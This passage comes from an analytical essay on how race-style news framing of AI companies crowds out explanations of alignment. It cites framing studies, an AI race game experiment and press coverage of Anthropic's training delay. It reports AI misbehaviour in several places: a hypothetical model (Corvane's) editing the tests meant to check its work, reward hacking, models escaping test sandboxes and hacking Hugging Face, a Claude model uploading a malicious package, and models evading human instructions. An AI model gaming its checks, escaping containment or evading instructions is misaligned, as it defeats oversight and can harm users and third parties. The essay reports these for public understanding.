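Explanations also lose detail each time someone passes them on. *Method, Mind, and Morality* combines an analysis of news and Twitter posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Several had trouble explaining their work even to people close to them, and one told her family, "I just sell data." Others could not keep up with the field themselves, and a manager complained that a person's skills become "antiquated overnight". The article warns that a call for strict regulation because superintelligence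 is coming may reach investors as the news that superintelligence is coming. It did not follow any message through the press, so this is a suggestion rather than a finding. But "Ostrel leads Corvane" is much easier to shorten without losing its meaning than an account of why retraining failed to generalise, so the race frame has an advantage even when no editor intends it.

Shortening can't be the whole explanation, because some of the professionals shared the public's misconception. One, who had sat on an AI ethics committee, argued that an AI can't be an agent of evil when it is "just doing as it was told".

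### Company sources and business pages

Reporters who depend on companies for stories may never hear of an AI system's faults, or may hear of them only in the company's words. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises a 2018 British study that found nearly 60 percent of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. If "unique" means the researchers counted each source once, the figure could understate companies' influence, because a spokesman quoted in twenty articles would count the same as a professor quoted in one.

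In the newspapers that Zai and colleagues coded for 2020 to 2022, by contrast, scientists had high standing in the debate alongside business, although the researchers had hypothesized that business would lead. Their study counted who interpreted AI, whereas the British study counted sources, so the difference doesn't show that reporters had begun to consult more scientists.

Journalists' reliance on companies for news partly causes strategy framing. A product announcement invites a comparison with the competitor's product, and Imbrie and colleagues found much of the race language they studied in press releases. This reliance can also keep explanation out of stories that don't mention a race, because a company announcing hospital software has no reason to discuss how the model might fail.

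For alignment, though, more company sources could mean more explanation. In 2018, most companies quoted on AI were selling something and had little to say about misalignment. AI labs now do much of the research on misalignment and publish some of their own failures, as Anthropic did in *Teaching Claude Why*. A reporter who refused to rely on company sources would miss those findings. The British figures are therefore a weak guide to how reliance on company sources affects alignment news today.

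Which news desk covers AI matters too. According to Nielsen, researchers in Canada found that the press there generally covers AI more as business news than as science and technology, and a review of 30 studies of AI coverage found that it was mostly positive and framed in economic terms. Business editors ask what a development means for sales, which leads to strategy stories when two companies are closely matched and earnings stories when they aren't. Neither is likely to explain reward hacking. Two other studies fit this pattern. Chuan and colleagues found that business articles mentioned risks much less often than other articles did, and Swain and Hobson found that stem cell stories explained more when they ran in science and health sections.

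If the desk causes both the race frame and the missing explanation, removing the word "race" from business stories would teach readers nothing new. Researchers could check this by comparing stories from the same desk. If race stories on the business desk explain alignment at least as often as other business stories do, the desk rather than the frame is responsible for the missing explanation. The same comparison on the science desk would show whether the frame crowds out explanation where explanation is normal.

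### Readers who want the contest

Editors may print race stories because readers choose them. In Trexler's account of news economics, a small, highly engaged audience provides most of the clicks, page views and shares that outlets depend on. These readers visit political websites far more often than the typical person, are more partisan and find politics more entertaining. Newspapers used to grow by selling copies to more customers. Now they also earn more when the same customer clicks again, and software shows editors which articles get those clicks. Trexler thinks outlets mistake this audience's intense interest for broad interest, and so write for people who already follow the story.

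He calls polls and election forecasts a "booming market", citing Iyengar, Norpoth and Hahn (2004) among others. Similarly, the American Press Institute found that stories with more strategy elements got more page views.

How far this applies to AI news is guesswork. Its core audience may include investors and people who work with the technology, who have practical reasons to want to know who is ahead. Many of them might also read a good account of why models cheat, particularly if their money or job depended on it. Clicks record only what people chose from the stories editors offered.

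Readers' demand for stories about contests makes the crowding-out claim much harder to test. Suppose AI news has two kinds of reader. Contest fans follow the companies' rivalry, and 10 percent of them could explain Corvane's edited tests. Curious readers want to know how things work, and 50 percent of them could explain the tests. Suppose also that neither group learns anything about alignment from newspapers, whatever they print. Two fictional newspapers each print what their own readers like.

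| | The Gazette | The Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Contest fans among its readers | 80% | 30% |
| Race stories in its AI coverage | 60% | 25% |
| Readers who could explain the edited tests | 18% | 38% |

People who like contests may choose race stories over articles about alignment. If that choice alone produced a gap of 20 percentage points in knowledge of alignment, a survey would find that people who read more race stories know less, although the race stories had contributed nothing to the gap. Adjusting for age and education would not remove it unless they tracked the taste for contests. Knowledge could also affect what people read, because someone who already knows what reward hacking is will probably get more out of an article about it and look for another.

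Even if the Gazette prints race stories because its readers like contests, the framing does real harm if those stories teach readers less than others would have. But the readers' taste does change the remedy, because an editor who drops the race stories may lose the contest fans and their subscriptions to a newspaper that kept them.

Experiments avoid the problem of readers choosing their own coverage because the researcher decides who reads what, so results such as Trexler's on recall are stronger evidence than any survey of newspaper readers. For the same reason, experiments can't show what people would have chosen to read. Outside the laboratory, researchers need something that changes the coverage without changing the readers. The sale of a newspaper to a chain might work, since Dunaway and Lawrence found that chains ran more game-framed stories. But a new owner may also dismiss the science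 reporter, which would lower readers' knowledge by itself.

### People who see little news

Better framing of AI news can't teach people who never see it. Van Aelst and colleagues describe a growing share of people who seldom or never follow the news, and say they may be especially common among the young and the less educated. Many others get news through social media. Researchers have repeatedly found that people learn significantly less from it than from traditional media, even when they feel they are learning.

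Among people who do follow the news, the link found between traditional news and knowledge sets an upper limit on what better framing could achieve. Interested people also learn from other sources, so the news adds less to their knowledge than the link suggests, and framing can change only part of what it adds.

Zoizner found that strategy framing lowered knowledge by an average of 0.31 standard deviations among people who had read or watched the news. If 40 percent of adults (an invented figure) follow AI news closely enough for its framing to matter, and every story switched from a strategy frame to an issue frame, average knowledge among all adults would rise by roughly 0.4 × 0.31, or 0.12 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of a question on the ten-question quiz used earlier as an example. Most of the public doesn't understand alignment, and a gain this small wouldn't change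 that.

The calculation may understate the effect of framing. Trexler points out that much political news now reaches people by accident, as a headline on a phone, and that paywalls and short browsing sessions keep them from reading the rest. Of the two Corvane headlines compared earlier, only the one about the edited tests would give such a reader the main point. The headline's frame could matter more for people who avoid the news but still see headlines on their phones than for subscribers who read whole articles. Avoiding the news is an alternative to strategy framing as an explanation for poor understanding among people who see no news, but it may make the framing more damaging for people who see only headlines.

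Using AI doesn't seem to make up for missing the news. In Mishra's data, 27 percent of regular chatbot users knew how a chatbot produces its answers, compared with 28 percent of everyone surveyed, and 44 percent of the users thought it looked the answers up in a database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means (49 percent against 52). Daily use may teach some vocabulary, since 41 percent of YouGov's daily users could identify "LLM", compared with 34 percent of the public. But users have no reason to ask how a chatbot learned when it works well, and they see only a wrong answer when it fails.

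## Can a story about rivalry also explain the safety problem?

Ostrel's lead might be why Corvane tested its model for two weeks instead of eight. If so, a reporter who left out the rivalry would leave out a cause of the safety problem. Critics of race coverage instead treat the lead as a distraction from the tests that Corvane's model edited.

This objection is harder to answer than doubts about any single experiment, because it challenges the distinction between strategy and substance. The distinction is fairly clear in election news, where a candidate's standing in the polls doesn't change what her tax plan would do. In AI news, which company is ahead may affect how long developers test a model and whether they release it.

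Amodei and Karpf disagree about the remedy, but both think competition can make AI more dangerous. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Karpf, who wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, quotes that sentence approvingly and calls the present race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A coder looking for the game frame would probably mark both remarks as game framing, even though they are claims about why AI might go wrong.

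### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this pressure with a game. They recruited 338 participants online and put them in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more points that round, whatever the rival chose. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. At the end, the company that had gone further won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were tied.

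Unsafe development carried a risk. A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all its points, with a probability of

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

The table shows what a company can expect to earn under these rules in a nine-round race with the 60 percent maximum, assuming each company makes the same choice in every round.

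| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company always Safe | 59 points | 5 points |
| Company always Unsafe | 49 points | 27 points |

A company does better by choosing the same plan as its rival, and both do best if both stay Safe. So even someone who dislikes risk has a reason to rush if she expects her rival to.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected participants' risk preferences, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices.

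They then explored the choices round by round, and the clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, which is the finding in the paper's title.

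The finding about falling behind is the shakier of the two. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, a barely significant effect (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

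Patterns that researchers find by exploring are more likely to be flukes than ones they predicted, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that theirs are associations, not proof of cause. A bigger problem for the objection is that every participant had a rival. The experiment can't show that people take more risks in a race than outside one, and a company with no competitor might also cut testing to save money. The setback also hurt only the company that took the risk, whereas a faulty AI model can hurt people who had no part in the decision. (Han had a grant for the work from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.)

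The rules rewarded copying, so participants who copied may simply have understood the game. Applying the result to AI companies assumes that they face similar rewards, which the experiment can't test. The experiment makes it plausible that a cautious company will rush if its rival does, but the belief that real laboratories do this rests mostly on argument and on what people in the industry say.

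Competition could also make companies more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread partly because companies compete for staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

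In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that this pushes others to speed up. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. A newspaper couldn't cover this dispute without covering the rivalry.

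### What the rivalry leaves unexplained

Suppose a newspaper reports that Corvane cut its testing from eight weeks to two because Ostrel was about to launch. Readers learn why Corvane cut the testing, but not what the testers would have looked for or whether six more weeks would have caught the edited tests. If a car maker skipped its brake tests to beat a competitor, readers could work out the danger themselves, because everyone knows what brakes are for. But few people know why testers try an AI model in situations unlike its training.

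Rivalry can therefore be part of the substance, but only the part about why a safety failure happened. It follows that an editor can't tell from a story's frame whether the story explains alignment. She could find out by asking people who have just read it to answer three questions in their own words, without looking back:

1. What is the problem?
2. What is the evidence for it?
3. What is anyone doing about it?

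For Corvane, good answers would be that the model edits the tests meant to check its work, that testers caught it doing so, and that the company retrained it and postponed the release, though the retraining stopped the editing only on the tests it used. A story that opens with Ostrel's lead passes if readers can give those answers. A solemn article that warns AI could escape human control and never mentions rivalry would probably fail the second question and perhaps the third.

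Some people would already know the answers or could guess them, so the editor should also ask people who haven't read the story. Fifty readers per version of a story would usually be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 30 percent to 60 percent. If a company has published no evidence for its claims, "they haven't shown any" should count as a correct answer to the second question, because a reporter who makes that clear has done her job.

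### Strategy and substance in one report

Most framing experiments give people either a strategy story or a substantive one, though real stories often contain both. *Versatile citizens* (Adriaansen, 2011) describes two experiments, written up with Claes de Vreese and Philip van Praag, that included a mixed version. The 451 participants were 18 to 25 years old and lived in Amsterdam, which was about to hold local elections. Some read a report about policy, some read one about the parties' strategies, some read one of similar length that combined the two, and a control group read nothing. One experiment's reports were about education and the other's were about cycling.

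Participants then rated statements about politicians from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more cynicism. The table groups participants by how many of three facts they knew about the city's government.

| | Policy only | Strategy only | Both | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable (279 people) | 3.92 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| More knowledgeable (172 people) | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.47 | 3.74 |

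Among more knowledgeable participants, cynicism was slightly lower with the mixed report than with any other version, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Adriaansen suggests that these participants trust politicians more when a report explains an issue and shows that parties disagree about it.

The result for the less knowledgeable is firmer and matters more for AI, since few people know much about alignment. Strategy news made them clearly more cynical, and the mixed report did not. Adriaansen concludes that strategic news is no cause for worry as long as it is also substantive. That is generous, because nearly all of the gap in cynicism between the strategy report and the mixed one came from the education experiment (4.27 against 3.61). For cycling, which Amsterdam's voters cared less about, the scores were 3.95 and 3.85.

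Neither experiment measured what participants learned, so they can't show whether readers of a mixed report would pass the three-question test. A pilot study gives a hint. In it, 349 students rated how much each report was about policy and how much it was about strategy. They rated the mixed report almost as focused on strategy as the pure strategy report (4.32 against 4.77), but its policy rating was only about halfway between those of the strategy report (3.36) and the policy report (4.70). A mixed report of fixed length has to drop some of the policy, and readers may notice the contest most.

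### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Weights are the settings a model learns in training, so anyone who steals them has the model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

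Reporters turned this into quite different news. Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, used "slips", a verb that suits a product missing its date. The page title of Fortune's article, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentioned that the shares had jumped. A CNN report, Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with another step by Anthropic, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

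These headlines could confuse a reader for a reason unrelated to the race frame. Pausing a release holds back a finished model, while delaying pretraining postpones a model that doesn't exist yet. Nolan also opened with the release before explaining that the company had pushed back training. Rojas (2026) cleared this up in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* by adding that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells.

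One of the openings that relied most on race framing also gave readers some of the best evidence of the safety problem. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, began with companies racing to release better models, and said that this "sometimes results in weird problems". The next two sentences described two cases in which AI systems had done real harm or risked it: AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Gangwar used the race to introduce these incidents but gave no reason to think that it had caused either one.

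Reporters who led with safety did not always do better. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) defines alignment in a clause and mentions models that "appeared to evade instructions from humans". Nolan defines both alignment and weights but gives no example of a model misbehaving. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, focuses on the legislation Amodei proposed and gives neither a definition nor an example. All three reports partly answer the third question, for example by reporting the delay or, in Nolan's case, the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work, but none describes what the people working on alignment will do.

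Amodei's announcement didn't make the safety problem easy to explain. He writes in the paragraph on the delay that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security", but he doesn't say what the standard is or how the company will know in January that it has met it.

The same facts fit two quite different openings of about sixty words. One leads with the company's position:

> Anthropic will begin training its next AI model at least six weeks late, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled, and shares in the company, which went public on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on Monday. Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

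The other leads with the work:

> Anthropic has delayed training its next AI model by at least six weeks to make the model harder to steal and better at doing what people intend. More than 100 employees who build models are moving to alignment, security and related work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January.

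The first opening leaves out what alignment means, who will work on it and the possibility of a longer delay. It also puts the share price next to the delay, so readers may conclude that the company delayed because it would benefit, which the facts don't establish. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and it was up about 7 percent when the market opened and 15.9 percent when it closed.

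The second opening leaves out what Anthropic might lose by delaying. Its readers can't tell whether six weeks is a sacrifice or a formality, because they don't know how close the competitors are. They also don't learn that Anthropic has just raised $81 billion from investors, who may not want it to wait much longer.

Readers of either opening would fail on the second question, because neither contains any evidence that alignment is still a problem. One sentence based on *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May, would help:

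In earlier research, Anthropic trained a model to pass a test of good behaviour and found that the model did no better on separate checks.

A reporter would have to avoid implying that this result caused the delay. But the sentence is short and fits either opening. It should go near the top, because Trexler found that hurried readers mostly learn what comes first.

The company-led opening could also work better as a race story. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in Time, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. If Anthropic's closest rival had also lost time, the six weeks may have set Anthropic back less than Amodei's comparison suggests. Nolan, Lotz and the Associated Press all left out OpenAI's pause.

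Reporters who follow the companies' finances and computing are also well placed to check whether the delay is real. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would be spending these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If reporters found out what the company's computers were doing in November and December, readers could judge how much of a safety measure the delay was.

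### Which advice to reporters has evidence behind it

In their article for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, Roth and Voitl give reporters five tips and Jay Rosen's maxim about covering the stakes instead of the odds. Experiments support covering the stakes more than they support dropping the odds. On average, people learn less about the substance from strategy news, and adding substance kept less knowledgeable readers in Adriaansen's study from becoming more cynical. But Valentino and colleagues found no extra loss from polls, and Zhao and Bleske found that polls were associated with more knowledge of the issues. Reporters can probably keep covering the odds if they also cover the stakes.

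The tip with the most support is to investigate safety concerns, real uses of AI and the effects on work, the economy and the environment. The support is indirect, since it comes from evidence about political news and favours covering substance in general. It doesn't help a reporter choose between these subjects, so she could follow the tip by writing about data centres and never cover alignment.

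Roth and Voitl also recommend emphasising collaboration over competition, but the evidence on this is discouraging. In GovAI's 2018 experiment, an article quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people did not significantly change support for cooperating with China. The advice could also lead reporters to leave out news about competitors that bears on safety. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, participants were more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had just chosen Safe. If companies behave at all similarly, it matters whether each knows that the others have slowed down.

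The other three tips depend on judgement. One is to be careful about equating new developments with progress. Roth and Voitl quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who notes that horse races run on tracks and AI progress does not, so extrapolating from recent advances can mislead. That is sensible, but the error can go in either direction. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reporter who had assumed a steady pace would have underestimated the improvement.

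The tip to cover policymakers more often could backfire. Nisbet and Huge found that strategy framing of stem cells and biotechnology grew when political reporters took over the subject, so more coverage of Congress might mean more stories about who is winning there. Reporters could reduce that risk by explaining what a proposed rule would require a company to test.

The last tip is to expose bias in AI systems, partly by examining their training data. Roth and Voitl recommend this because biased systems harm people, which is reason enough without an experiment. It may also be a good way to introduce alignment. A hiring program trained on prejudiced decisions can score well at matching them without choosing the best applicants, much as Corvane's model can score well without doing its job. Roth and Voitl also suggest asking what guardrails would make any given AI system safe and fair. A reporter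 could then ask how the company knows that the guardrails work.
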